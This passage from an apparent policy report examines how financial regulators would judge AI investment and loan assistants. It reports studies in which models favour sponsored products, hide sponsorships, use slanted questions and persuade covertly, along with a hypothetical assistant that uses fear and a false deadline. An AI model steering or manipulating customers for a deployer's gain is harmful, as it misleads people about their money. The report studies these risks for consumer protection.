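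Capacity for loss is how much a person can lose without serious harm to their plans, which is different from their willingness to take risks. A customer might describe themselves as adventurous and still be unable to absorb a large loss. FINRA's definition of risk tolerance covers both "ability and willingness" to lose money, and the SEC expects advisers to consider both whether clients can tolerate the risks and whether they want to.

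A 1.5% charge on 60,000 is 900 in the first year, compared with 120 for the index fund at 0.2%. SEC staff say cost is always relevant but never the only consideration, so a firm can recommend the more expensive of two products if something else about it outweighs the price for that customer. The deployer would have to explain what this customer gets for the extra 780 a year, and the assistant offers no such explanation.

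Firms also have to consider alternatives. In the US, the staff expect a firm to compare the options reasonably available through it, starting early in the process rather than after it has chosen a product. The bulletin cites settled cases from 2021 and 2022 against three advisory firms, including O.N. Investment Management and Rothschild Investment Corp. The firms had put clients' money in money market funds that generated revenue-sharing payments, without considering cheaper funds that were available. EU and UK rules similarly require firms to assess whether an equivalent product could meet the client's needs, taking account of cost and complexity.

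The index fund would fix the cost but not the two-year problem, because it also holds shares. A savings account or a short-term government bond would be better for the 20,000. An index fund might well be suitable for the other 40,000 if the customer has a pension that covers their living costs, which the assistant failed to ask about.

Under the US rules, selling only its own share funds is a weak defence for a deployer whose assistant recommends an unsuitable one. The SEC staff point out that the most appropriate product on a short menu may still not be in the customer's best interest, and that the firm must then recommend nothing from the menu. An assistant therefore needs to be able to tell a customer who needs their money in two years that the deployer has nothing suitable. A deployer that measures its assistant by sales is unlikely to train it to do that.

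### The record

In the US, brokers have some freedom over how much they write down. Under FINRA's risk-based approach to Rule 2111, recommending an ordinary large-company share generally needs no written justification, while a complex product may need a good deal. A broker that decides not to ask about one of the listed customer facts must document why it is irrelevant. For best-interest recommendations, the SEC's staff say that firms don't have to record their comparison of alternatives, but may struggle to demonstrate compliance if they don't. The staff consider a record particularly important where a recommendation looks inconsistent with the customer's objectives or involves a conflict of interest, both of which are true of INVESTMENT.

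EU and UK firms must give retail clients a suitability report that explains how the recommendation meets the client's objectives and circumstances. They must normally provide it before the transaction.

Software makes some of this easier. A deployer can keep the whole conversation, and an examiner who reads it will find both the 20,000 and the false deadline. An assistant can also write a suitability report in seconds. But a good report does not make a bad recommendation suitable, and a language model's report on its own recommendation may not describe what determined that recommendation.

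### How much of the customer's information models use

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether language models use the information that suitability requires. They invented 1,000 clients who varied in age, income, savings, debt, number of dependants, risk tolerance, investment experience, timeline, education and marital status. They used a sampling method that spread the clients across the range of each characteristic and kept the characteristics almost uncorrelated, so that they could separate the effect of age, for example, from that of income. This is much harder with real clients, whose characteristics tend to be correlated.

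Four models then acted as financial advisers: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano. For each client, they chose from 20 types of product, ranging from savings accounts to cryptocurrency, set the percentage of the money to put into each chosen type, and wrote a rationale. Each model did this once without tools and once with compulsory web search.

Ross and Lo grouped the products into seven classes, such as shares, bonds and cash. For each class they fitted a surrogate model, a simpler statistical model that predicts the language model's allocation from the client's details. The surrogate shows how much each detail contributes to the prediction. If it predicts the allocations well and relies almost entirely on one detail, the language model is probably doing something similar. Ross and Lo call this reliance on one detail "heuristic collapse".

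They measured it with a number called feature concentration (FC). Each of the k client details has a share, s, of the total importance, and the shares add up to 1. Squaring the shares and adding them gives:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

The result ranges from 1/k, when every detail counts equally, to 1, when only one counts. Two invented assistants that use four details show how it behaves:

| Detail | Assistant A | Assistant B |
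|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 40% | 85% |
| Time horizon | 30% | 5% |
| Need for cash | 20% | 5% |
| Age | 10% | 5% |
| **Feature concentration** | 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = **0.30** | 0.7225 + 3 × 0.0025 = **0.73** |

Dividing 1 by the result gives a rough count of the details that really affect the recommendation, about 3.3 for assistant A and 1.4 for assistant B.

GPT-4o's allocations to shares scored 0.78, slightly worse than assistant B. The surrogate explained 88% of the variation in those allocations, so the score is fairly reliable. GPT-4o gave aggressive clients shares and conservative clients bonds, largely regardless of income. Ross and Lo report that risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88% of the predictive weight "across most models", but in their detailed results only two of the four models fall within that range.

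| Weight on risk tolerance, without web search | Shares | Bonds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% |

The difference is larger for cash, which matters most to the customer in INVESTMENT. GPT-4o put 82% of the weight on risk tolerance, whereas GPT-5.4 put the most weight, 30%, on the client's liquid assets.

Web search cut GPT-4o's concentration for cash by 65% and led all four models to spread clients' money over more kinds of investment. But it also led the three GPT-5.4 models to give different clients more similar portfolios, perhaps because their searches turned up the same current products. The models almost never searched unless the instructions required it.

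High concentration is sometimes appropriate. GPT-4o's allocations to tax-advantaged accounts depended mainly on whether the client had an education goal, which is sensible when the options include a college savings plan. Ross and Lo also cite Fieberg and colleagues, who tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles in 2025, found the same reliance on stated risk tolerance and considered it broadly appropriate. Ross and Lo object that people misjudge their own tolerance, overstating it when markets are rising and understating it after losses. ESMA's suitability guidelines reflect some of this concern and direct firms to balance clients' self-assessments with objective criteria.

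An average over 1,000 clients can also hide a rare but decisive fact. Suppose only 20 of them needed a large sum soon, and a model correctly kept that money out of shares every time. That need would still have a small share of the importance, because it made no difference to the other 980 clients. A model that wrongly ignored the need would be just as hard to spot. An examiner would therefore want to test individual cases like INVESTMENT, changing only the date when the customer needs the money and checking whether the recommendation changes.

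The models' age limits how far the findings apply to current assistants. GPT-4o dates from May 2024. The GPT-5.4 models were current when the paper appeared in April 2026, but OpenAI has released stronger ones since. Ross and Lo conclude that scale alone doesn't solve the problem, but they found much less of it in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-4o. Four models from one developer are too few to establish a trend.

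The experiment found weak personalisation, which is different from manipulation. The models had no product of their own to sell and no customer to pressure, and relying too heavily on risk tolerance did not favour any particular seller. No investor read the rationales, so nobody measured whether they bypassed a reader's reasoning. A model could treat every aggressive client alike and still explain its choice honestly. The advice might be unsuitable, and a deployer that advertised it as fully tailored might be misleading people, but the recommendation itself would not be manipulative.

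### Good products sold badly

The suitability test doesn't cover the assistant's manner either. It judges whether the product fits, and INVESTMENT fails mainly because of the 20,000 and the charges. Changing the recommendation and the assistant's manner separately shows how little one depends on the other. The table assumes that the customer has a pension that covers living costs.

| Version of INVESTMENT | Suitable? | Manipulative? |
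|---|---|---|
| All 60,000 in the deployer's fund, with fear and a false deadline | No | Yes |
| 20,000 in a savings account and 40,000 in an index fund, with the same fear and false deadline | Probably | Yes |
| All 60,000 in an index fund, calmly explained, because the assistant misread "two years" as "twelve years" | No | No |

In the middle version, the customer gets a sensible plan but still suffers process harm. In the last version, the adviser's honest mistake exposes the customer to a serious loss, and good faith is no defence if the adviser was careless. If the customer had typed "twelve" by accident, the adviser would probably not be liable, since the SEC considers it generally reasonable to rely on what clients say about their circumstances.

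Manipulation can also affect suitability by distorting the customer's answers. FINRA warns that a broker may not be able to rely on those answers if its questions were so confusing or misleading that they tainted the process. An assistant collects a tainted answer if it describes pensioners running out of money and then asks whether the customer is "comfortable taking some risk to avoid that". With a model like GPT-4o, which based its allocations to shares almost entirely on stated risk tolerance, that one answer could determine most of the portfolio, and the recommendation would still match the customer's file.

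### Rules on how firms sell

The same regimes also directly regulate what a firm tells its customers. Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to disclose in writing any material fees, and any material limits on what it may recommend, by the time it makes the recommendation. The general principles attached to Rule 2111 require brokers to deal fairly with the public in their sales efforts. FINRA's Rule 2210 requires communications to be fair and balanced, and bans false, exaggerated or misleading claims.

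The anti-fraud provisions in section 206 of the Advisers Act apply to investment advisers and protect prospective clients as well as existing ones. This fills a gap in the suitability rules because, under FINRA's guidance, Rule 2111 does not apply to a recommendation made to a potential investor who never acts on it. If someone sees through a false deadline and closes the app, they have not received an unsuitable recommendation under that rule, but an adviser may still have tried to deceive them.

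MiFID II and COBS require firms to act honestly, fairly and professionally in the client's best interests, and to make their communications fair, clear and not misleading. Under the detailed rules, a firm must not disguise or obscure important statements or warnings, and if it mentions an investment's possible benefits, it must also indicate the risks fairly and prominently.

All of these regimes cover the false deadline, whichever fund the assistant recommends. Whether they cover silence about the index fund is less clear. A firm does not have to list its competitors' products in every message, but an assistant that called the firm's own fund good value without mentioning a cheaper one on the same platform would probably be misleading.

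The talk of running out of money is the hardest part. The danger is real, so an assistant could bring it up five times before naming a fund without saying anything false. An examiner would have to argue that the conversation as a whole was unfair or unbalanced. The best evidence would be that the assistant dwelt on the danger and left out the effect of the charge.

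## Checking whose interests the assistant serves

After checking whether a recommendation fits the customer, an examiner also needs to know why the assistant made it. A conflict of interest is a reason, usually money, for an adviser to favor an answer that is worse for the customer. Both conversations contain one. In INVESTMENT, the deployer collects the charge on its own fund and may earn nothing if the customer buys an index fund from another company. In LOAN, the partner pays the deployer.

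Under Regulation Best Interest, a conflict is an interest that might incline a broker, "consciously or unconsciously", to make a recommendation that is not disinterested. Here too, a conflict exists if the deployer had an interest that might have biased the answer, regardless of the model's intentions.

### Where the conflict enters

An examiner checking a human adviser would start with how the adviser earns money. An assistant earns nothing, but the deployer's interests can still influence its answers in several ways.

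| Route | What it could look like | What an examiner would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator instructions | The deployer's hidden instructions tell the model to favour its own fund | Every version of the instructions, with dates |
| Training targets | The deployer rewards the model for conversations that end in a purchase | The measure it rewarded, and the model's answers before and after |
| Ranking | The search tool behind the assistant lists the most profitable products first | The ranking formula and the unranked list |
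| Paid placement | A lender pays to appear, or pays for each borrower | Contracts and payments for each product |
| House menu | The model can see only the deployer's own funds | The product list, and the assistant's answers when nothing on it fits |
| Choice of questions | The assistant asks about growth and never about charges | Transcripts, read for what the assistant left out |

Operator instructions are the easiest to check because they are written down, while the effects of training are harder to check. If a deployer rewards sales during training, the model may learn to dwell on customers' fears because frightened customers buy more, and a reviewer would find no written instruction to do so.

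The choice of questions is the least obvious route. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, illustrates it with two pairs of headphones. One pair is much more comfortable, the other is much better on another feature, and their battery life is the same. The assistant asks only whether the shopper cares more about comfort or battery life. Two imaginary shoppers truthfully answer "comfort", but the second cares three times as much about the feature the assistant left out. Both get the comfortable pair, which is wrong for the second shopper, and the two transcripts are identical.

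Li then simulated 40 shopping cases. A language model asked one question, a simulated shopper answered honestly, and a separate recommender chose between two products without knowing which was sponsored. After a neutral question, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. The figure was still 40% when Li told the questioner that the platform would benefit from one product but that the questioner should remain helpful. It rose to 70% when Li ordered the questioner to leave out the rival product's best feature. That order left the shopper worse off than the neutral question did in 12 cases and better off in none.

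No real shoppers took part, and all the products followed one template, so the 30-point rise is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. But an examiner who inspected only the recommender would have found nothing wrong. An AI judge reviewed 20 of the conversations with deliberately slanted questions and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, including five that were clearly poor choices. A separate check for whether the question covered the real trade-off flagged all 20.

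The assistant in INVESTMENT could do the same by asking whether the customer cares more about growth or about having a well-known fund manager. Either answer would sensibly lead to a share fund, and the 20,000 would never come up.

### Disclose, mitigate or eliminate

A US broker must have written policies to identify all conflicts associated with its recommendations, and must at least disclose them or else eliminate them. The text in the eCFR adds stricter duties for some conflicts:

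- The broker must mitigate conflicts that give an individual working for it an incentive to put their own interest, or the firm's, ahead of the customer's.
- If it restricts its menu, for example to its own funds, it must prevent the restriction from producing recommendations that put its interest first.
- It must eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses based on selling specific securities within a limited period.

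The duty to mitigate covers only incentives for "a natural person", which creates a gap for AI. A broker that pays its salespeople extra for selling its own fund must reduce that incentive. If it replaces them with an assistant trained to sell the same fund, no natural person is making the recommendation. On a literal reading, the broker can then satisfy this part of the rule by disclosing the conflict.

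Other parts of the rule still apply. The broker may not put its own interest ahead of the customer's in any recommendation, and the SEC said when it adopted the rule that the standard "cannot be satisfied through disclosure alone". The duty on restricted menus would also cover an assistant that can offer only house funds. The gap matters most for an assistant that can recommend any fund but has learned to prefer the deployer's. In that case, an examiner would have to prove the bias from the recommendations themselves.

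Registered investment advisers must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully and fairly and get the client's informed consent. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, the disclosure must be specific enough for the client to understand the conflict and decide whether to accept it. An adviser that always earns money from the funds it recommends cannot write that it "may" have a conflict. The law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel notes that the SEC does not let clients waive the fiduciary duty entirely. It also describes industry concern about a statement in the SEC's draft that disclosure alone sometimes cannot cure a conflict. Under the slightly softer final text, an adviser that cannot explain a conflict well enough for the client to give informed consent must eliminate the conflict or reduce it until the client can.

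That test is hard to meet with a language model. A client usually consents when opening an account, but a deployer can rewrite the assistant's instructions every week. It is doubtful that the client's consent covers conflicts of interest introduced later.

UK rules rely less on disclosure. Investment firms must take appropriate steps to prevent or manage conflicts of interest, and may rely on disclosure only as a last resort. They must also act in the client's best interests and follow specific rules on inducements, which are payments or benefits from third parties. Since the end of 2012, firms that give retail customers personal recommendations on investment products have generally not been allowed to take commission from the product's provider, so the customer pays for the advice instead. For many other investment services, a third-party payment is allowed only if it improves the service,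 does not interfere with the duty to act in the client's best interests, and is disclosed.

The commission ban does not stop a firm from recommending its own fund and collecting the fund's charge, although the FCA limits how far that charge may subsidise the advice. The deployer in INVESTMENT would therefore be accountable mainly under the best-interests and suitability rules.

LOAN falls under different rules. A UK credit broker must disclose the existence and nature of a commission that could affect its impartiality or the customer's decision, and must give the amount if the customer asks. In the US, the main question is whether the paid steering is abusive.

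### Schwab's robo-adviser

The SEC has already dealt with a conflict of interest in an algorithm. Schwab Intelligent Portfolios is a robo-adviser that chooses and manages a portfolio for each client. Charles Schwab advertised it as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. Every portfolio held some cash, which Schwab moved to its own bank. The bank lent the money and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

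For example, suppose a client with a 60,000 account holds 10% of it in cash. If the bank earns 2.5% by lending that cash and pays the client 0.5%, it keeps 120 a year. This equals a 0.2% fee on the whole account, but the client never sees a charge.

Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the company's own data showed that the cash would make clients less money for the same risk under most market conditions. The SEC's head of enforcement said the amount was really "decided by how much money the company wanted to make". Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay about $52 million in repaid profits and interest, plus a $135 million penalty, over disclosures made between March 2015 and November 2018.

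Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* (2022) emphasises that the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations and had addressed the matters years earlier. Because the case was settled, no court tested the SEC's reasoning. Six days before the settlement, a federal judge in California had dismissed a class action over the same product (ThinkAdvisor, 2022).

The case is still a useful precedent for AI assistants, because the SEC treated a setting in an automated system as the firm's own conduct and judged it by what the firm knew. However, the SEC charged Schwab with failing to disclose the conflict, and did not claim that holding the cash was itself forbidden. It also had good evidence, because Schwab had measured how the cash affected clients' returns. If a deployer has never compared its assistant's recommendations with the alternatives, an examiner would find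 no such analysis. A rule requiring firms to look for these conflicts would therefore be valuable.

### The rule the SEC withdrew

In July 2023 the SEC proposed such a rule for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive data analytics. It would have covered any algorithm, model or similar method, clearly including language models, that a firm used with investors and that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs" investment-related behaviour or outcomes.

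The proposal would have required a firm to identify any use of the technology that took the firm's own interests into account, and to test the technology before introducing it and periodically afterwards. The firm would then have had to decide whether the resulting conflict put its interest ahead of investors'. If so, it would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, because disclosure would not have been enough. The proposal also required written policies and records.

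This would have closed the gap in Regulation Best Interest, since the duty applied whether or not any natural person had an incentive. The assistant in INVESTMENT could still have recommended the deployer's fund, but only if the deployer's earnings from it did not influence the recommendation in a way that put the deployer's interests ahead of the customer's.

The two Republican commissioners and much of the industry opposed the proposal. Critics pointed out that the definition was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet or a simple retirement calculator. They argued that existing duties already dealt with conflicts, that the SEC was abandoning its long reliance on disclosure, and that firms would give up useful tools to avoid the cost of testing them. The objection to the definition's breadth was strong, but the claim that existing law was sufficient was weaker, at least for brokers, because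 their duty to mitigate conflicts is limited.

The SEC put a revised version on its agenda in 2024 but did not issue one. In June 2025, under a new chairman, it withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. It said it did not intend to finalise any of them and would issue a new proposal if it decided to act. That leaves Regulation Best Interest and the Advisers Act as the main federal conflict rules for AI investment advice.

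### How models behave with a sponsor

All of this would matter less if language models ignored their deployers' commercial interests. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 23 models do. Each model acted as the assistant on a flight-booking website, with instructions that encouraged but did not require it to favour certain airlines that paid the site commission. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much as the other. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, choosing the sponsors at random each time.

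Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to customers who seemed well off 64% of the time, and to those who seemed poor 49% of the time.

Telling a model to consider only the customer's interests helped in many cases. But it usually backfired with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. So an examiner who finds "always put the customer first" in an assistant's instructions still has to test what the assistant does.

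In another experiment, the customer asked to book a particular airline, and every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the price 21% of the time.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models gave sponsored recommendations 47% of the time on average. This figure depends a good deal on which language model is used as the judge to classify the replies. With two other judges, it was 65% and 71%. Classifications varied even more between judges on whether a model had concealed a sponsorship, so the original experiment's 65% figure for concealment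 is fairly uncertain.

Maier and colleagues found that raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The model responded to the instruction to favour an airline and to what the customer could afford, but hardly at all to what the website earned. A small payment from the partner in LOAN could therefore bias an assistant as much as a large one.

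### The loan test

The experiment closest to LOAN involved payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans. A customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The instructions named well-known payday lenders for the model to promote when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit", so the model could easily justify not promoting them.

Wu and colleagues tested ten models. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the lenders in at most 1% of trials, while each of the other models did so in at least 60%. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next reached 100% with little or no reasoning. The difference shows that a model can decline to follow a commercial instruction when the product is likely to hurt the customer.

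In the replication, the open-weight models promoted a payday lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. These counts may be too high, because Maier and colleagues searched the replies for the lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would count as promotion. They read 30 replies by hand and put the resulting error below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that, since the error rate could still be nearly 10% even if all 30 had been classified correctly.

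Most of these models are now old. Wu and colleagues' newest ones date from late 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since replaced their models. The rates for current assistants could be much lower or higher. But the problem may not disappear by itself. Qwen3.6, released in April 2026, still recommended the expensive flight in 73% of trials.

### What customers can do

Maier and colleagues also tested whether customers could protect themselves by adding a sentence of no more than 30 tokens (roughly, short words or pieces of words) to their flight request.

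| What the customer added | Sponsored picks, ten open-weight models | Sponsored picks, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| "Act as my independent travel adviser" | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| "Ignore instructions to favour sponsors" | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| "Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule" | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| "List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one" | 1.0% | 0.0% |

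(The wording in the table is a paraphrase.)

The last request almost eliminated sponsored recommendations, and Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to ask for a table would be an inexpensive and effective defence. But the request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest option. That instruction worked nearly as well without a table, and nobody tested the table by itself.

Asking for a neutral table would help less in LOAN. The travel assistant had access to both flights, so a neutral table had to include the cheaper one. If the assistant in LOAN has access only to the partner's loan, the table will list only that loan. Choosing the cheapest option is also a poor rule for someone deciding between a savings account and a share fund. Maier and colleagues do not expect this defence to work for payday loans, because the people who most need to compare loans may be too short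 of time or money to think of asking.

### How customers respond

The flight tests measured what models recommend, and *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people do with such recommendations. In two randomised experiments, 2,012 US readers of e-books each chose a book from a real catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

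Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. The others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the percentage of each participant's named books that were sponsored, averaged across participants, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

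| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chatting by itself made little difference. The large increase came when the model had instructions to persuade, and the results were similar for all five models. Only 22.3% of people reported noticing any bias when the model tried to persuade them openly, and 14.6% did when it tried to hide what it was doing.

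People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had attached doubts and caveats to the others or described them perfunctorily. The models also praised sponsored books, but praise was a weaker predictor of people's choices. Salvi and colleagues did not control which tactics the models used, so they cannot be certain that these tactics caused the choices. Still, the pattern resembles the silence about the index fund in INVESTMENT, which would not violate a rule against false statements.

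Labels and a warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from no effect to a fall of about 12 points, and the labelled and unlabelled groups took part a few weeks apart. Labels may help a little, but sponsored choices stayed far above the 22 to 27% in the groups that nobody tried to persuade.

It is hard to say whether these people were worse off. When offered a dollar in place of the book, about a third of them kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, but most people who had kept a book still wanted it. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were presumably about as good as the rest. The experiment therefore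 shows process harm much more clearly than outcome harm.

### From flights and books to finance

A customer deciding about 60,000 has more reason to be careful than someone choosing a novel. In the Yonder survey, most people who used AI when shopping for a financial product also checked other sources. Such caution could make steering less effective in finance, but Salvi and colleagues leave the question open.

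Other differences probably make it worse. Anyone can see that one flight costs twice as much as another, but 1.5% and 0.2% both look like small numbers. A reader finds out within a few chapters whether a book is any good, while the customer in INVESTMENT would need years to notice the effect. Perhaps most important, the sponsored books were no worse than the others. In finance, the payment to the seller often comes out of what the customer pays, so the product an assistant has most reason to recommend can easily be the one that costs the customer most.

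The finding that these models will follow a commercial instruction is more likely to hold for financial assistants, which often run on the same general-purpose models, than the exact rates are. A bank might add filters and human checks that the models in the experiments lacked, but it would have to show that they work. Of these experiments, only the payday test involved a financial product, and it did not measure how many borrowers would have taken the loan.

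### Is disclosure enough?

Disclosure can fail in two ways. The assistant may omit it, as happened in most of the flight conversations where a model raised a sponsored option. A deployer can prevent this by having ordinary software display the disclosure instead of relying on the model. The customer may also see the disclosure and be persuaded anyway, a problem that better software does not solve.

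The results for labels are a particular problem for the Advisers Act, which depends on informed consent. Even with a warning beforehand and labels on the screen, participants had an average detection score of only 35%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw that a book was sponsored without realising that the model's arguments were slanted too. A client who knows that an adviser earns money from a fund, but not that the adviser has talked down every alternative, has not really understood the conflict.

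A more useful disclosure would include the comparison that an assistant with a conflict of interest tends to leave out. In LOAN, "we receive a payment from this lender" gives the customer grounds for suspicion but nothing to act on. Adding "a loan at 14% would cost you about 1,670 less" would give them a reason to choose differently. None of these experiments tested that kind of disclosure on people, so it is only a promising idea.

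The evidence is better for removing the conflict than for disclosing it. When a model had no instruction to persuade, placing sponsored books first made people only slightly more likely to choose them. A deployer could therefore keep ads in a separate part of the screen and keep any commercial goal out of the model's instructions and training. Li's experiment indicates that this separation has to cover the questions as well as the final ranking. Disclosure would still be worthwhile for any remaining conflict, such as a menu of house funds, but it is inadequate as the only remedy for a persuasive assistant.

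### Should assistants be fiduciaries?

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes the broader remedy of holding conversational assistants to a fiduciary standard like that of lawyers, doctors and investment advisers. The law imposes fiduciary duties where one person relies on another who knows more and could exploit them. Erickson argues that assistants create the same kind of dependence because they talk like attentive advisers and learn intimate facts about their users, who cannot see the incentives behind an answer. On this argument, a company that designs its product to seem like a trusted adviser should accept an adviser's responsibilities.

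A fiduciary assistant would disclose a conflict of interest, eliminate it, or decline to answer if the conflict was serious enough. In Erickson's example, which is close to LOAN, an assistant whose platform had received funding from payday lenders would have to disclose the funding when someone asked about small-business loans. A fiduciary assistant would also protect users' information and be willing to tell them they were mistaken, even if they used it less as a result.

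Erickson argues that the duty of loyalty can fall on the companies that design and deploy an assistant. This is enough to answer the objection that an assistant is a tool and nobody expects loyalty from a tool, and it avoids any debate about whether software can be loyal. The SEC took the same approach when it held Schwab responsible for its algorithm. Erickson also replies that assistants give advice, while tools such as hammers do not.

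Some also object that the duty would be unworkable or would hold back a young industry. Erickson points out that law firms and medical practices could make the same complaint, yet they manage. But a lawyer takes on a limited number of clients for defined matters, and can turn away a client whose interests conflict with another's. A general-purpose assistant answers millions of people on almost any subject, and advertisers often pay for the service. A duty limited to particular activities, such as advising on someone's own savings or debts, would be much easier to define and enforce.

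Critics also worry about autonomy, because an assistant bound to act in people's best interests might overrule them. Erickson wants an adviser that explains risks and then mostly respects the user's choice, but admits it is hard to say which harms the adviser should prevent. This is easier to decide in finance than in most areas. If the customer in INVESTMENT understands the charge and the two-year problem and still wants the share fund, a loyal assistant can let them buy it, but it cannot hide the problem to get the sale.

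Courts may be reluctant to extend the duty themselves. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged customers' finance and took commission from lenders did not owe those customers a fiduciary duty, because the dealers were openly pursuing their own interests in a sale. One customer still won under consumer credit law. The court found his relationship with the lender unfair, partly because of a poorly disclosed commission equal to 55% of the total charge for credit. An assistant that presents itself as a neutral helper is easier to mistake for a loyal adviser than a car dealer is, but its deployer would use the comparison to argue against a duty.

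The proposal would change little for registered investment advisers, which are already fiduciaries. The Schwab subsidiaries that ran the robo-adviser were fiduciaries too, and that duty gave the SEC grounds to act, but only after clients had held the cash for more than three years. The proposal would make more difference to general-purpose assistants and loan comparison apps, whose users often have no comparable duty of loyalty to rely on. Much would depend on which of Erickson's options the law required. If a label were enough to satisfy the duty, customers would be about as exposed as the readers who saw the word "Sponsored" and chose the book anyway.

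## Applying the UK Consumer Duty and consumer law

The Consumer Duty covers all of an authorised firm's dealings with its retail customers and requires the firm to check how they fare. It is therefore much harder to satisfy just by putting the right words on a screen, which is enough for many disclosure rules even if customers don't understand them. The guidance accompanying the Duty also lists manipulation as an example of bad faith.

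### How the Duty works

Principle 12 in the FCA's Handbook requires a firm to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA's *PRIN 2A.2 Cross-cutting obligations* contains three rules that apply at every stage. A firm must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. Principle 12 requires nothing beyond these rules, so a firm breaches it only by breaching at least one of them.

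More specific rules cover four outcomes:

- **Products and services:** the firm designs a product for a defined group of customers and distributes it to them.
- **Price and value:** what customers pay is reasonable compared with what they get.
- **Consumer understanding:** the firm's communications equip customers to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions.
- **Consumer support:** customers can use a product, switch, complain or leave without unreasonable barriers.

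Under the Consumer Duty, a firm must act as a prudent firm would when doing the same business with the same product. Prospective customers count as retail customers under the FCA's *PRIN 2A.1 Application and purpose*. The Duty therefore protects someone who sees through a false deadline and closes the app, though FINRA's suitability rule would not.

The Duty applies only within the regulatory perimeter, except for some unregulated work that authorised firms do in connection with regulated business. Within the perimeter, it covers every firm with a material influence on customer outcomes, even if the firm never deals with customers directly. According to the FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty*, a firm that only provides IT systems has no such influence. A firm that uses another company's tool to meet its obligations is still responsible for them, and should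 use the tool only if the outputs are fit for purpose.

The FCA published that guidance in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared, and "providing IT systems" poorly describes training a model that determines what each customer is told. Most model developers are not authorised, so the Duty does not apply to them regardless of the exception. But an authorised company that tuned a model to sell funds and supplied it to other firms could struggle to rely on the exception, because the test is how much discretion over customer outcomes a firm exercises in practice.

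### The guidance on manipulation

The Handbook defines good faith as honesty, fair and open dealing, and acting consistently with customers' reasonable expectations. In its examples, a firm fails this standard by "seeking inappropriately to manipulate or exploit retail customers", for instance by using their emotions or behavioural biases to mislead them or create demand for a product. A firm also fails it by taking advantage of a customer's circumstances in a way that is likely to harm them.

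The Handbook marks binding rules with an R and guidance with a G. The duty to act in good faith and the definition of good faith are rules, while the examples are guidance. The FCA cannot discipline a firm only for departing from guidance. It would have to show that the firm did not act in good faith, and would cite the example as its published view of what the rule means.

The wording leaves a firm some room to argue. "Inappropriately" implies that some influence on emotions is acceptable, as it surely is when an adviser warns a client that their savings may run out. "Seeking" suggests a purpose, and a deployer could reply that nobody there wanted the assistant to frighten anyone. The guidance on foreseeable harm is more useful here because it doesn't require a purpose. Under it, a firm should ensure that "no aspect of its business" unfairly exploits customers' behavioural biases or vulnerability.

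The Duty also has explicit limits. A firm may pursue a profit, and the Duty does not make it a fiduciary or require it to give advice if it had no such obligation before. The firm need not protect customers from a risk inherent in a product, such as a fall in share prices, if it reasonably believes they understood and accepted it.

### The three rules applied to INVESTMENT

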